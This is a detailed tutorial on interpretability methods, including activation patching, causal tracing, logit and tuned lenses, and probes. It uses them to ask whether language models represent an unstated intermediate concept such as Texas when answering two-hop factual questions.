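# Tracing how an intermediate concept feeds into a language model's factual prediction

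## Background: how a model might get from Dallas to Texas to Austin

A large language model reads a text and scores every piece of text that could come next. After "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a good model scores "Austin" highest. Most people would reach that answer by thinking of Texas, although the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Researchers want to know whether some part of the model's activity also stands for Texas, and whether the answer depends on that part.

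In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined this prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The prompt has since become a stock example. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces it through Google's much smaller Gemma-2 2B, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses 100 prompts of the same kind, half with a US state as the unstated intermediate concept and half with a country.

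That missing middle term is the *intermediate concept*, and each step of factual lookup (from city to state, or from state to capital) is a *hop*. Many papers call the intermediate concept a *bridge entity*, including *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024). In that paper's example, "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

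### Two explanations of a correct answer

The model may look up the answer in two steps, first getting from Dallas to Texas, then combining Texas with the request for a capital to get Austin. Alternatively, it may have memorised a direct link. Dallas, Austin and the word "capital" surely occur near each other in a lot of training text, so a model could learn to go from Dallas to Austin without representing Texas. Researchers call this a *shortcut*.

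Either a two-step lookup or a memorised link could produce the correct answer, so accuracy on this one prompt doesn't show which the model uses. Researchers can distinguish them by changing the model's internal representations. If they replaced its representation of Texas with one of California and changed nothing else, a two-step lookup would produce Sacramento, whereas a memorised link would still produce Austin. The two can also operate together, as Lindsey and colleagues concluded they do in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the remaining question is often how much each contributes.

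The line between one-hop and two-hop questions is also not always sharp. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* gives the example of "the 17th US president", a phrase that introduces Andrew Johnson so often that a model can treat it almost as another form of his name. The dataset in that post avoids such phrases and combines facts that rarely appear together in text, for instance by asking for the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Without writing intermediate steps, Gemini 3 Pro answered 46 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly, or 60 per cent when meaningless filler tokens followed the question. The older GPT-4 got 9.7 per cent. Connecting Dallas to Austin is far easier, and the mechanism a model uses for it may not be the one it uses for the Tesla question.

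In a second example, the intermediate concept is itself a capital. The prompt "The river that flows through the capital of France is the" has the answer "Seine", and the intermediate concept is Paris. In "The capital of France is", Paris would be the answer. Whether a concept is an intermediate therefore depends on the prompt, and the same internal representation of Paris might serve in both. This example is also harder to interpret than the Texas one. If a researcher finds Paris inside the model, the model may be using it to reach "Seine", or may be leaning towards "Paris" as a (wrong) answer. A direct link from France to the Seine that bypasses Paris is also quite plausible, because the two are closely associated.

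### What happens inside a transformer

All the models in question are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. At every token position the model keeps one running vector, the *residual stream*, which each layer reads and adds to. For position $i$ and layer $\ell$,

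$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of the layer's attention part and $m$ that of its MLP part (the letters stand for "multi-layer perceptron").

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention *heads*, and each head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, takes the weighted sum of what it reads there, and adds the result to the current position. Because heads read nothing from later positions, the vectors at "capital" and "state" in the Dallas prompt can't hold any information about Dallas, which comes after them. If "Dallas" is a single token, anything the model infers from it must be at "Dallas" itself or at the final "is".

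An MLP works within one position. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to get a vector of the right size to add back. The numbers in the middle are the activities of the layer's *neurons*. One common view is that the MLP acts as a store of facts, in which a certain pattern in the incoming vector (Dallas, say) triggers the addition of another (Texas).

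After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed *unembedding* matrix. This gives one raw score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The model turns logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each and dividing each result by their sum, so a token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as probable.

### Features, and the trouble with single neurons

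Language models usually have no single neuron that stands for Texas. Most neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The standard explanation, *superposition*, is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they cannot give each concept its own neuron.

For example, four neurons can represent six concepts if each pair of neurons stands for one concept. Each neuron then takes part in three concepts. Knowing that neuron 1 is active narrows the concept to three candidates, and knowing that neuron 2 is also active identifies it. The scheme relies on few concepts being active at once. If all four neurons are active, the concepts for pairs 1-2 and 3-4 look the same as those for pairs 1-3 and 2-4.

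For this reason researchers mostly look for *features*. A feature is a direction in the model's activity that represents a concept people can recognise, or a learned unit that detects such a direction. A Texas feature is active at a given position to the extent that the vector there points in the Texas direction. Researchers name a feature by looking at the passages of text on which it is most active, and the names are rough. Lindsey and colleagues concede that the notion of a feature itself remains fuzzy.

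Neurons may be more useful for explaining a model's behaviour than earlier comparisons suggested. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that those comparisons measured the MLP's output, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together. When they measured the neurons themselves, they needed about a hundredth as many units to account for the model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. When they also used a better method to score the neurons, about 200 accounted for the behaviour almost completely, which is as few units as learned features require. On the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 whose descriptions made sense, including some for Texas and some that promote the word "Austin". But one of the "Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un", and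 one in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston. So neurons are useful at least in groups, but it would still be rash to treat any single one as "the Texas neuron".

### How a model recalls one fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, proposed an account of how a model recalls a single fact, or one hop, and most later work starts from it. For each of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, they took about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. In a typical prompt, "Beats Music is owned by", the answer is "Apple", Beats Music is the *subject* and ownership is the *relation*. They then prevented the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions, over a window of several layers at a time, and measured the change in the answer's probability. Blocking the relation words cut it by 35 to 45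 per cent, while blocking the subject cut it by up to 60 per cent and had its effect at later layers.

From this and some further experiments they derived three stages:

1. The position of the subject's last token gathers attributes of the subject. When the experimenters translated the vector there into vocabulary words, "Iron Man" gave "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark", and in the upper-middle layers nearly half of the top 50 words for a subject were related to it. The early MLPs do most of this work: silencing them in GPT-2 reduced the share of related words by about 88 per cent, against less than 30 per cent for attention.
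2. Information about the relation reaches the last position.
3. Attention from the last position to the subject extracts the attribute that the relation calls for. In GPT-2 the correct answer was the top word in some attention layer's output for 68 per cent of prompts. In the subject's own vector it had ranked about 1,000th on average, so attention was selecting it from among many candidates.

This describes only the usual case, since nearly a third of the study's prompts showed no such extraction by attention. Later work supports the order of events. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) copied the last position's vector from one prompt's run into another's in four newer models. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, a vector from a prompt about the language of France could change the answer from "Paris" to "French" from about layer 6 onward. A vector from a prompt about the capital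 of Japan could change it to "Tokyo" only from about layer 18. The country's identity was already available in early layers at the country's own position, where the same kind of copying worked 90 to 100 per cent of the time.

Other findings fit this account less well. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identifies heads that attend to the relation words and promote many attributes of the right type, whatever the subject. Such a head for capitals would raise the scores of both "Austin" and "Sacramento", and its contribution to Austin's score would not depend on Dallas or Texas. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers through which a subject's vector must pass before the model can answer. The sets generally contained several layers with gaps between them, and for most facts a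 second, deeper set also worked, which makes it hard to say where in the model a fact is stored.

The three-stage account also covers only one fact. It explains how Texas might become available at the position of "Dallas", but getting from Texas to Austin takes another lookup, which has to happen in later layers. If the model works out Texas at layer 20, it cannot use state capitals stored at layer 10. *Hopping Too Late*, which studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", found that models resolve the intermediate (John Lennon) in early layers and begin the second hop only afterwards. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) found that, in a 28-layer Qwen2.5 model, the second hop starts reading its intermediate in the middle layers and has finished by layer 24. Cutting attention to the intermediate from that layer on leaves the answers intact. The sequence may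 well be less orderly than these findings suggest, as *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that the later concept is often easier to decode at the last position than the earlier one.

### Direct and indirect effects

A model could get from Dallas to Austin in two steps, first linking Dallas to Texas and then Texas to Austin, or it could use a memorised link directly from Dallas to Austin. According to the two-step explanation, the model's prediction comes from the path through Texas.

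The *total effect* of replacing Dallas with Oakland in the first box is the whole change in the last box when everything in between is free to respond, so that Texas becomes California. The *direct effect* is the change that remains when the middle box is held at Texas, which must have come over the arch. The *indirect effect* is the change that passes through the middle box, and one can look for it by leaving Dallas in place and changing only Texas to California. The direct effect would equal the total effect if the model relied only on memorisation, and would be zero if it used only a two-step lookup.

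Suppose, using invented numbers, that changing Dallas to Oakland lowers the logit of "Austin" by 6, but by only 2 when the middle box is held at Texas. The remaining 4 went through Texas if the contributions add up, but in a transformer they often do not. Either route might be enough on its own to produce the answer, in which case disabling just one would change nothing, and testing each separately would miss the contribution of both. This is a practical concern, given the redundancy that Hochman and colleagues found.

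Which effects count as direct also depends on which boxes we draw. The arch stands for everything in the model apart from the Texas representation, including many attention heads and neurons. If we draw one of these as a fourth box, some of the direct effect becomes indirect.

### Present, used, and by what route

The statement that a model "thinks of Texas on the way to Austin" combines three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is *presence*, the claim that Texas, rather than some other state, can be identified from the activity at some position and layer. *Use* is the causal claim that changing this activity changes the answer in the way one would expect from the concept. *Route* is a claim about which components produced the representation of Texas, which ones read it, and how the result reached the output.

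A concept can often be read from a model's internal vectors at a position where the answer does not depend on it. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". A simple readout at the last position identified the country 92 to 100 per cent of the time from layer 12 on. But replacing the entire vector there with one from a prompt about another country did not change the answer at any layer up to 20. At the city's position, Merin replaced only the part of the vector that distinguishes one country from another, and the answer became the other country's capital in 79 per cent of pairs.

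Whether a model uses a concept it represents can also depend on the task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and found "Spanish" among the concepts they could read from its internal activity, whatever they asked it to do. When they replaced that representation with one for "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo. When they made the same swap and asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

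A successful exchange of this kind doesn't show how the model gets from the country to the capital. One commenter in the discussion of *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* distinguishes techniques that find the variables in a model from techniques that find the algorithm operating on them, and Merin's experiment is one of the former. It shows that the country matters at the city's position. The model might then move the country to the last position and combine it there with the request for a capital, or it might look up the capital at the city's position and send only that.

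## Choosing prompts and patching whole activations

Merin used *activation patching* when overwriting the vector at the last position with one from a prompt about another country. In this technique, a researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves part of its internal activity. The researcher then runs the model on a second prompt, overwrites the corresponding part with the saved activity, and measures how the output changes. Some papers call this interchange intervention or causal tracing. The coarsest form replaces the whole residual-stream vector at one layer and one position. Researchers usually start with this form because they don't need to know how the model represents Texas. The drawback is that the patch also replaces the many other things the vector encodes.

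### Choosing the prompts

An experiment on "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" only makes sense if the model knows that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. So the researcher first tests each fact separately. A model that fails either test may still answer "Austin", but probably not by the two-step lookup that the experiment is meant to find.

A model can recall both facts separately and still answer the combined question incorrectly. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, used two-hop questions such as the capital of the tennis player Rod Laver's country. They kept a question only if the model answered each hop correctly on its own and failed two further prompts designed to catch shortcuts. Llama 3.1 70B answered 3,538 of the remaining 10,059 English questions correctly, or 35 per cent. Patching studies mostly use questions that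 the model gets right, so their findings may not apply to questions it gets wrong.

The *comparison prompt* should differ from the original as little as possible. Replacing Dallas with Oakland changes the intermediate concept from Texas to California and the answer from Austin to Sacramento, with no other change in wording. The model should pass the same checks on Oakland, California and Sacramento.

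The two city names should also have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. Tokenizers differ, so the researcher has to check this for each model. Hochman and colleagues, for example, chose comparison subjects that matched in type, number of tokens and position.

If no such match exists, the researcher has to decide which positions correspond. *Context Is King* (2026) aligns names of unequal length at their last tokens, which seems sensible because models tend to gather information about a name at its last token. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a looser method for long prompts with fixed headings, which matches the headings and interpolates between them. In a prompt as short as the Dallas one, an error of a single token could put the city's vector where the verb's should be.

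The answers need checking too, because the score usually depends on their first token. One of the ready-made capitals prompts in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* is about Cancun, so the intermediate concept is Mexico and the answer is Mexico City. If both start with the token "Mexico", a score based on that token can't distinguish them.

Patching can only locate activity that differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching between it and "The Louvre is in" shows where the model handles the landmark. Patching between it and an Italian translation shows where the model represents the language. Patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" can show what determines which attribute the model recalls.

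Patching between the Dallas and Oakland prompts also can't reveal a component that recognises a request for a capital, because that component does the same thing in both. Kim and colleagues instead chose to keep the intermediate concept and the answer the same, and patched between versions of a question in different languages. Their layer-by-layer results therefore bear mainly on how the model handles language.

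### Running the grid

With the prompts chosen, the experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on the Dallas prompt and save the residual-stream vector at every layer and position.
2. Run it on the Oakland prompt and record the logits of "Austin" and "Sacramento".
3. Run it on the Oakland prompt again, but at one layer and position overwrite the vector with the one saved from the Dallas run. Let all later layers compute as usual.
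4. Record the two logits again, and repeat step 3 for every other layer and position.

Everything after the patch can respond to it, so the change in the output is the total effect of that vector. (Limiting the change to one route requires a refinement called path patching.)

Much of the grid is predictable because the vectors before the city name are the same in both runs, so patching them changes nothing. If the city is one token, only the city and the final "is" are left to patch. In a 32-layer model, patching each of them after every layer takes 64 runs.

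The ends of the grid are predictable as well. Patching the city's position before the first layer simply turns Oakland back into Dallas, which restores the original answer completely. So does patching "is" after the last layer, because the model computes its output from that vector alone. Patching both positions at the same layer also restores everything. What the researcher wants to know is what happens in between, as in these invented results, where 1 means that the patch fully restored the original preference for Austin and 0 means that it had no effect:

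| Where the patch goes in | At the city | At "is" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before layer 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| After layer 8 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| After layer 16 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| After layer 24 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| After layer 32 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Here most of the information that determines whether the model predicts Austin or Sacramento leaves the city's position between layers 16 and 24. But patching would give the same numbers whether the vector at that position represented "Dallas", "Texas" or "Austin", because the comparison prompt changes all three.

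A residual-stream vector contains the contributions of every earlier layer. To find out which layer added the important part, one can patch the output of a single attention layer or MLP, then the output of a single head or neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this order, from coarse to fine. The effects usually get smaller as the patches get finer, because many components each contribute a little.

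### Scoring a patch

The usual score is the *logit difference*:

$$LD = \text{logit}(\text{Austin}) - \text{logit}(\text{Sacramento})$$

A positive value means that the model prefers Austin. Its size varies from one pair of cities to another, so researchers often convert it to a *normalised recovery*:

$$R = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{comparison}}}{LD_{\text{original}} - LD_{\text{comparison}}}$$

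Suppose that the logit difference is 3.0 on the Dallas prompt and −2.0 on the Oakland prompt, and that a patch raises the latter to 1.5. The recovery is

$$R = \frac{1.5 - (-2.0)}{3.0 - (-2.0)} = \frac{3.5}{5.0} = 0.70$$

In terms of probability, Sacramento is about 7 times as likely as Austin before the patch, and Austin is about 4.5 times as likely as Sacramento after it. Recovery can fall below 0 or rise above 1. It also becomes unreliable when the denominator is small. If the two prompts differ by only 0.2, a change of 0.1 counts as a recovery of 0.5.

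The logit difference has two main advantages. First, components add vectors to the residual stream, and logits are close to a linear function of the final vector, so the effects of different components are on roughly the same scale. Second, subtracting one answer's logit from the other's cancels any effect that raises both equally, so a head that promotes every state capital, like those identified in *Summing Up the Facts*, would score about zero.

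Probability is a worse score when the answer starts out very unlikely or very likely. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises a probability of 0.2 per cent to 1.5 per cent, but raises one of 27 per cent to 73 per cent. The same contribution from a component could therefore look negligible in one experiment and decisive in another.

Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed this with sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small has two attention heads that make the correct name less likely. That name's average probability was already only 0.03 in the comparison run, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022,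 too little to stand out from the other heads, but both heads stood out when the effect was measured by logit difference.

A patch can also raise the logit difference just by lowering the wrong answer's logit. Suppose Austin's logit is 10 and Sacramento's is 12 in the Oakland run. A patch that disrupts the model and lowers Sacramento's logit to 10.5 gives a recovery of 0.30, even though Austin's logit hasn't changed. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this a particular concern because a comparison run tends to give the wrong answer a high probability, so almost any disruption will lower it. They advise checking the two answers separately and computing several scores, since that takes little compute compared with running the model.

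The term "logit difference" can be misleading because Kim and colleagues use it for the change in a single token's logit between the unpatched and patched runs. That measure doesn't subtract a second answer's logit, so it doesn't cancel a general boost to the logits.

### Patching in both directions

The four steps above copy activity from the original Dallas run into the Oakland comparison run. They test *sufficiency*, meaning whether this activity is enough to bring back Austin when the rest of the input points to Sacramento. A researcher can also copy activity from the Oakland run into the Dallas run. If Austin then loses its lead, the activity that the patch replaced was *necessary*. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first direction denoising and the second noising, and warn against treating them as symmetric.

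Suppose the model has two routes to Austin, say a lookup through Texas and a memorised link from Dallas, each through its own attention head. The table below gives the logit difference in two imaginary models. One favours Austin if either head supports it, and the other only if both do.

| Run | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dallas prompt, no patch | 3.0 | 3.0 |
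| Oakland prompt, no patch | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Oakland prompt, one head copied from the Dallas run | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| Dallas prompt, one head copied from the Oakland run | 3.0 | −2.0 |

In the model where either head is enough, patching in one head from the Dallas run fully restores Austin. Replacing that head in the Dallas run doesn't hurt the answer, because the other head is still enough, so someone who tested only for necessity would conclude that neither head mattered. In the model that needs both heads, patching in one restores nothing, but replacing one removes the answer, so someone who tested only for sufficiency would miss both.

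With a real comparison prompt, the same patch can test sufficiency or necessity, depending on which answer the researcher measures. Copying the Dallas vector into the Oakland run tests whether that vector is sufficient for "Austin" and whether the Oakland vector it replaces is necessary for "Sacramento". Results can therefore change when the researcher swaps the roles of the two prompts, even though neither city is more fundamental than the other.

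Real models contain spare routes. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" heads, which start doing a job when a patch disables the head that normally does it. In one study the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so the disabled head still looked important, but much less so than it was. Hochman and colleagues may have found another example. They patched repeatedly and found a second set of layers for about four facts in five in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, but they could not tell whether the models use these sets normally or only when a patch blocks the usual layers.

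A late component can also appear to do work that earlier components did. Heimersheim and Nanda give the invented example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination and promotes "Prize". If the comparison prompt consists of random words, copying the neuron's activity from the original run restores "Prize", but copying only the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing. The reverse test, which copies activity from the random-word run into the original run, shows that the model needs both.

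The neuron succeeds alone because its activity already reflects what the head did. For the same reason, a high recovery at the final "is" after layer 24 wouldn't mean that the model looked up the capital in that layer, since the lookup could have happened in any earlier one. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general problem with patching activations: a component may matter because it gathers or amplifies signals from elsewhere. They instead copy weights between two versions of a model to find where training has written an ability into it.

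### Causal tracing, and noise instead of a comparison prompt

Much of the interest in patching for factual recall began with Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Their method, *causal tracing*, runs the model three times on the same sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", with no comparison prompt. The first run was normal. In the second, they added Gaussian noise to the vectors that represent the subject's tokens, with three times the spread of the model's token vectors. This usually stopped the model from predicting "Seattle". In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector from the first run, then measured how much of the answer's probability returned.

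They did this for 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and two regions of the grid stood out:

- *An early site* in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Restoring a single vector there, at layer 15, brought back 8.7 points.
- *A late site* in the last layers, at the last token of the prompt. Meng and colleagues found this one unsurprising, since the model is about to produce its answer there.

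At the early site, restoring MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the late site. Meng and colleagues also restored a vector at the subject while holding the later MLPs there at their damaged values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs, so the MLPs in between seemed essential. They proposed that these MLPs recall facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues gave a broadly similar three-stage account a year later.

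Zhang and Nanda then tested how much these results depended on the method. They assembled 145 pairs of matched factual prompts, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, and patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL using either noise or the matched prompt. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. Matched prompts produced a much less noticeable peak, between a half and a fifth as high, depending on how many layers they patched together.

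Causal tracing restores MLP outputs over a window of neighbouring layers, up to ten at a time. With windows of three, five and ten layers, Zhang and Nanda found peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. Patching single layers gave a fairly weak peak. Patching a window may show what several layers do together, but its peak doesn't establish that a single layer there stores the fact.

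The choice of score also affected how important the subject's last token appeared. When Zhang and Nanda used real comparison prompts, the total effect at that token was 4.3 times the total at the subject's middle tokens if they measured probability, but only 1.2 times if they measured the logit difference.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise and real prompts give different results because noise gives the model inputs unlike any in its training data, so that components stop behaving normally. They found some evidence for this in the sentences about John and Mary. Certain heads in GPT-2 small normally direct 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. When the experimenters switched which name was correct, the heads attended to the new one. With noise, the heads divided their attention almost evenly, 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring a set of earlier heads then repaired the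 prediction under the name switch but only about half repaired it under noise.

These results are compatible with a real early site, and Zhang and Nanda do not claim otherwise. In some arithmetic tasks, real prompts gave sharper peaks than noise did. Experiments without noise, including Merin's at the city name, also point to the subject's position. The narrower claim, that a small band of middle-layer MLPs holds the fact, depends much more on the choice of method.

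Both guides recommend using real comparison prompts wherever possible. Heimersheim and Nanda add that results with noise depend heavily on the noise's strength, because a model can recover the correct answer when the noise is only slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used. Noise remains an option when no suitable prompt of equal length exists, and researchers still use it. *Layer-Order Inversion*, for example, copies vectors from a noised run into a clean one and measures the fall in probability.

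Another alternative is to replace a component's activation with its average over a set of prompts. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, did this for prompts such as "The capital of France is", averaging over many countries. This obscures which country the prompt names but keeps what the prompts have in common. It also doesn't require choosing a particular wrong answer, so they compared the correct capital's logit with the average logit of the whole vocabulary. The averaged activation may still be one that the model never produces itself.

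### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to choose where to edit a model. Their method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model completes a sentence with a new, false fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. The method worked well, and one could take that as confirmation that tracing had found where the model stores the old fact.

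In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work better at layers with larger tracing effects. For each of 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 28-layer model, they measured the tracing effect at several layers and then edited those same layers. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8 per cent.

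One reason may be that there was little left to predict, since ROME's average success score was above 96 per cent at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. But this can't be the whole explanation, because they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those experiments the choice of layer explained much less of the variation (58.5 per cent on average), yet tracing still explained at most about 3 percentage points more.

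They reply that tracing and editing have different aims. Tracing finds where a vector carries information about a fact while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing involves looking for a place where changing the weights will alter the model's later output. A new fact inserted at one layer might override information that builds up at several others, so a layer can be a good place to edit even if it didn't store the original fact. Hochman and colleagues suggest a related explanation. If several layers must transform the subject's vector in turn, changing any necessary step could change the answer, wherever the knowledge is stored.

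The objection therefore undermines editing as a check on patching more than it undermines patching. Wang and Veitch (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They searched for the best possible edit at a given location and found that edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that its location had any special role. In the Dallas example, high recovery at the city's position after layer 16 would show that the vector there can determine the answer, but not that layer 16 stores the location of Dallas or that someone should edit that layer to make the model place Dallas in another state.

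### Patching in two recent studies

More recent experiments tend to add controls that the early ones lacked. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) studied "mixture-of-experts" models, in which each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks, the experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. They added noise to the subject, as Meng and colleagues did, but scored the result by the logit difference between the true answer and a chosen false one. They chose a layer using 128 facts and measured its effect on 128 others, to avoid picking one that did well by chance.

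In Qwen3-30B, the search selected layer 44 of 48. Restoring that layer's expert output at the last position raised the logit difference by 0.90 on the new facts. A single expert, one of the eight that the router selects for each token, accounted for 0.46 of this. Lu and colleagues then made two checks:

- They separated the two logits. Of the 0.46, 0.39 came from a rise in the true answer and only 0.07 from a fall in the false one, so the patch was mostly not just damaging the alternative.
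- They inserted the same expert's contribution from a different fact. The logit difference fell by 0.03, so the effect depended on the particular fact and wasn't a general boost.

The result was still modest, since restoring this expert alone never made the true answer the model's top choice. In a second model, Mixtral, restoring a whole layer also worked, but the expert that the search selected did worse than the layer's other active experts. The effect came from the pair of experts that the router had chosen together. A successful patch of a whole layer is therefore little evidence of whether a smaller part of the layer could produce the effect alone. Because Lu and colleagues patched only the last position, their experiment also can't show where the models first retrieved the fact.

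Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, relied more on the design of the comparison prompt. They gave CodeLlama-13B short texts that place objects in numbered boxes and then ask what one box contains. The answer is in the text, so the model doesn't have to recall a stored fact, but the same design can be applied to factual recall. Their comparison text listed the boxes in a different order and used different objects. If the vector at the last token carried the object, copying it into the original run should have made the model name an object from the comparison text. If the vector carried only a position in the list, the model should have named the object at that position in the original text. When they copied vectors in the middle layers, the model often named the object from the original text that matched the copied position.

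A similar design could separate two of the possibilities that the Dallas and Oakland prompts cannot distinguish. Suppose the comparison prompt is about the largest city in the state containing Oakland, and the researcher copies the vector at "Oakland" over the one at "Dallas" in the original prompt, which is about a state capital. If the model has already computed the answer at the city's position, it might output "Los Angeles". If it combines the place with the question only later, it should output "Sacramento", though that result would still leave open whether the vector carried California or only Oakland.

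## Reading the intermediate concept out of each layer

Patching the vector at "Dallas" could fully restore the answer without showing whether that vector represents Texas, Dallas, or Austin. Researchers try to determine this with a *readout*, a procedure that converts a vector into words or into a score for one concept. They run the model on the Dallas prompt, save the residual-stream vector after every layer at "Dallas" and at the final "is", and apply the readout to each.

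A readout that ranks "Texas" above "California" on the Dallas prompt should reverse that order on the Oakland comparison prompt. If "Texas" ranks high on both, the readout probably favours that word whatever the input. A sentence about a delayed flight from Dallas would be another good control. If "Texas" ranks just as high there, the model probably infers the state whenever it reads "Dallas", whether or not it has to name a capital.

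### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest readout is the *logit lens*, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist proposed in 2020. It takes a vector $h$ from an intermediate layer and applies the model's last steps to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$\text{logit lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h))$$

Here "norm" rescales the vector, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. Geva and colleagues used nearly the same projection to find "Marvel" and "Avenger" in the vector for "Iron Man".

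The logit lens assumes that the direction for "Texas" is the same in the middle of the model as in the last layer. This assumption is reasonable near the output, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, but it often fails in earlier layers. Suppose vectors have just two numbers, and in the last layer the first number stands for Texas and the second for soup. If layer 10 uses the second number for Texas, and later layers move it to the first, then the vector $(0, 3)$ at layer 10 means Texas, but the logit lens would decode it as soup.

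The *tuned lens* corrects for such changes by replacing $h$ with $A_\ell h + b_\ell$ before the last steps. Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

That training target makes the tuned lens less useful for finding an intermediate concept. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied both lenses to a two-hop prompt whose intermediate was Mars and whose answer was "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the model. The logit lens produced fragments such as "vah" below 58 per cent of the depth, and gave Mars and then "red" only in the upper layers. Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens detects early signs of what kind of word is coming and then outputs the most likely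 word of that kind. An early "red" therefore doesn't mean the model had already worked out the answer.

The tuned lens should do even worse at the city's position. The word after "Dallas" in the prompt is "is", so a lens that predicts the next word is unlikely to produce "Texas". In two of Gurnee and colleagues' tests, the next token was a full stop or a line break, and the tuned lens recovered almost none of the intermediates.

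### Trained probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to detect one chosen concept. For Texas, the researcher collects vectors from prompts that do and don't involve the state, then fits a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$P(\text{Texas} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is high for the first group and low for the second. An even simpler probe subtracts the average vector of the second group from that of the first and uses the difference as $w$. Unlike the logit lens, a probe doesn't need the concept to have a name in the model's vocabulary, or to lie along the same direction in every layer. It only assumes that a single direction separates the two groups.

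The main danger is that the probe learns some other difference between the examples. If the Texas examples all ask for the capital, $w$ might be a direction for Austin rather than Texas. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this by averaging over prompts that implied the same intermediate through different clues and asked different questions about it. For Texas, one prompt might mention Dallas and ask for the capital, and another might mention the Alamo and ask for the state flower.

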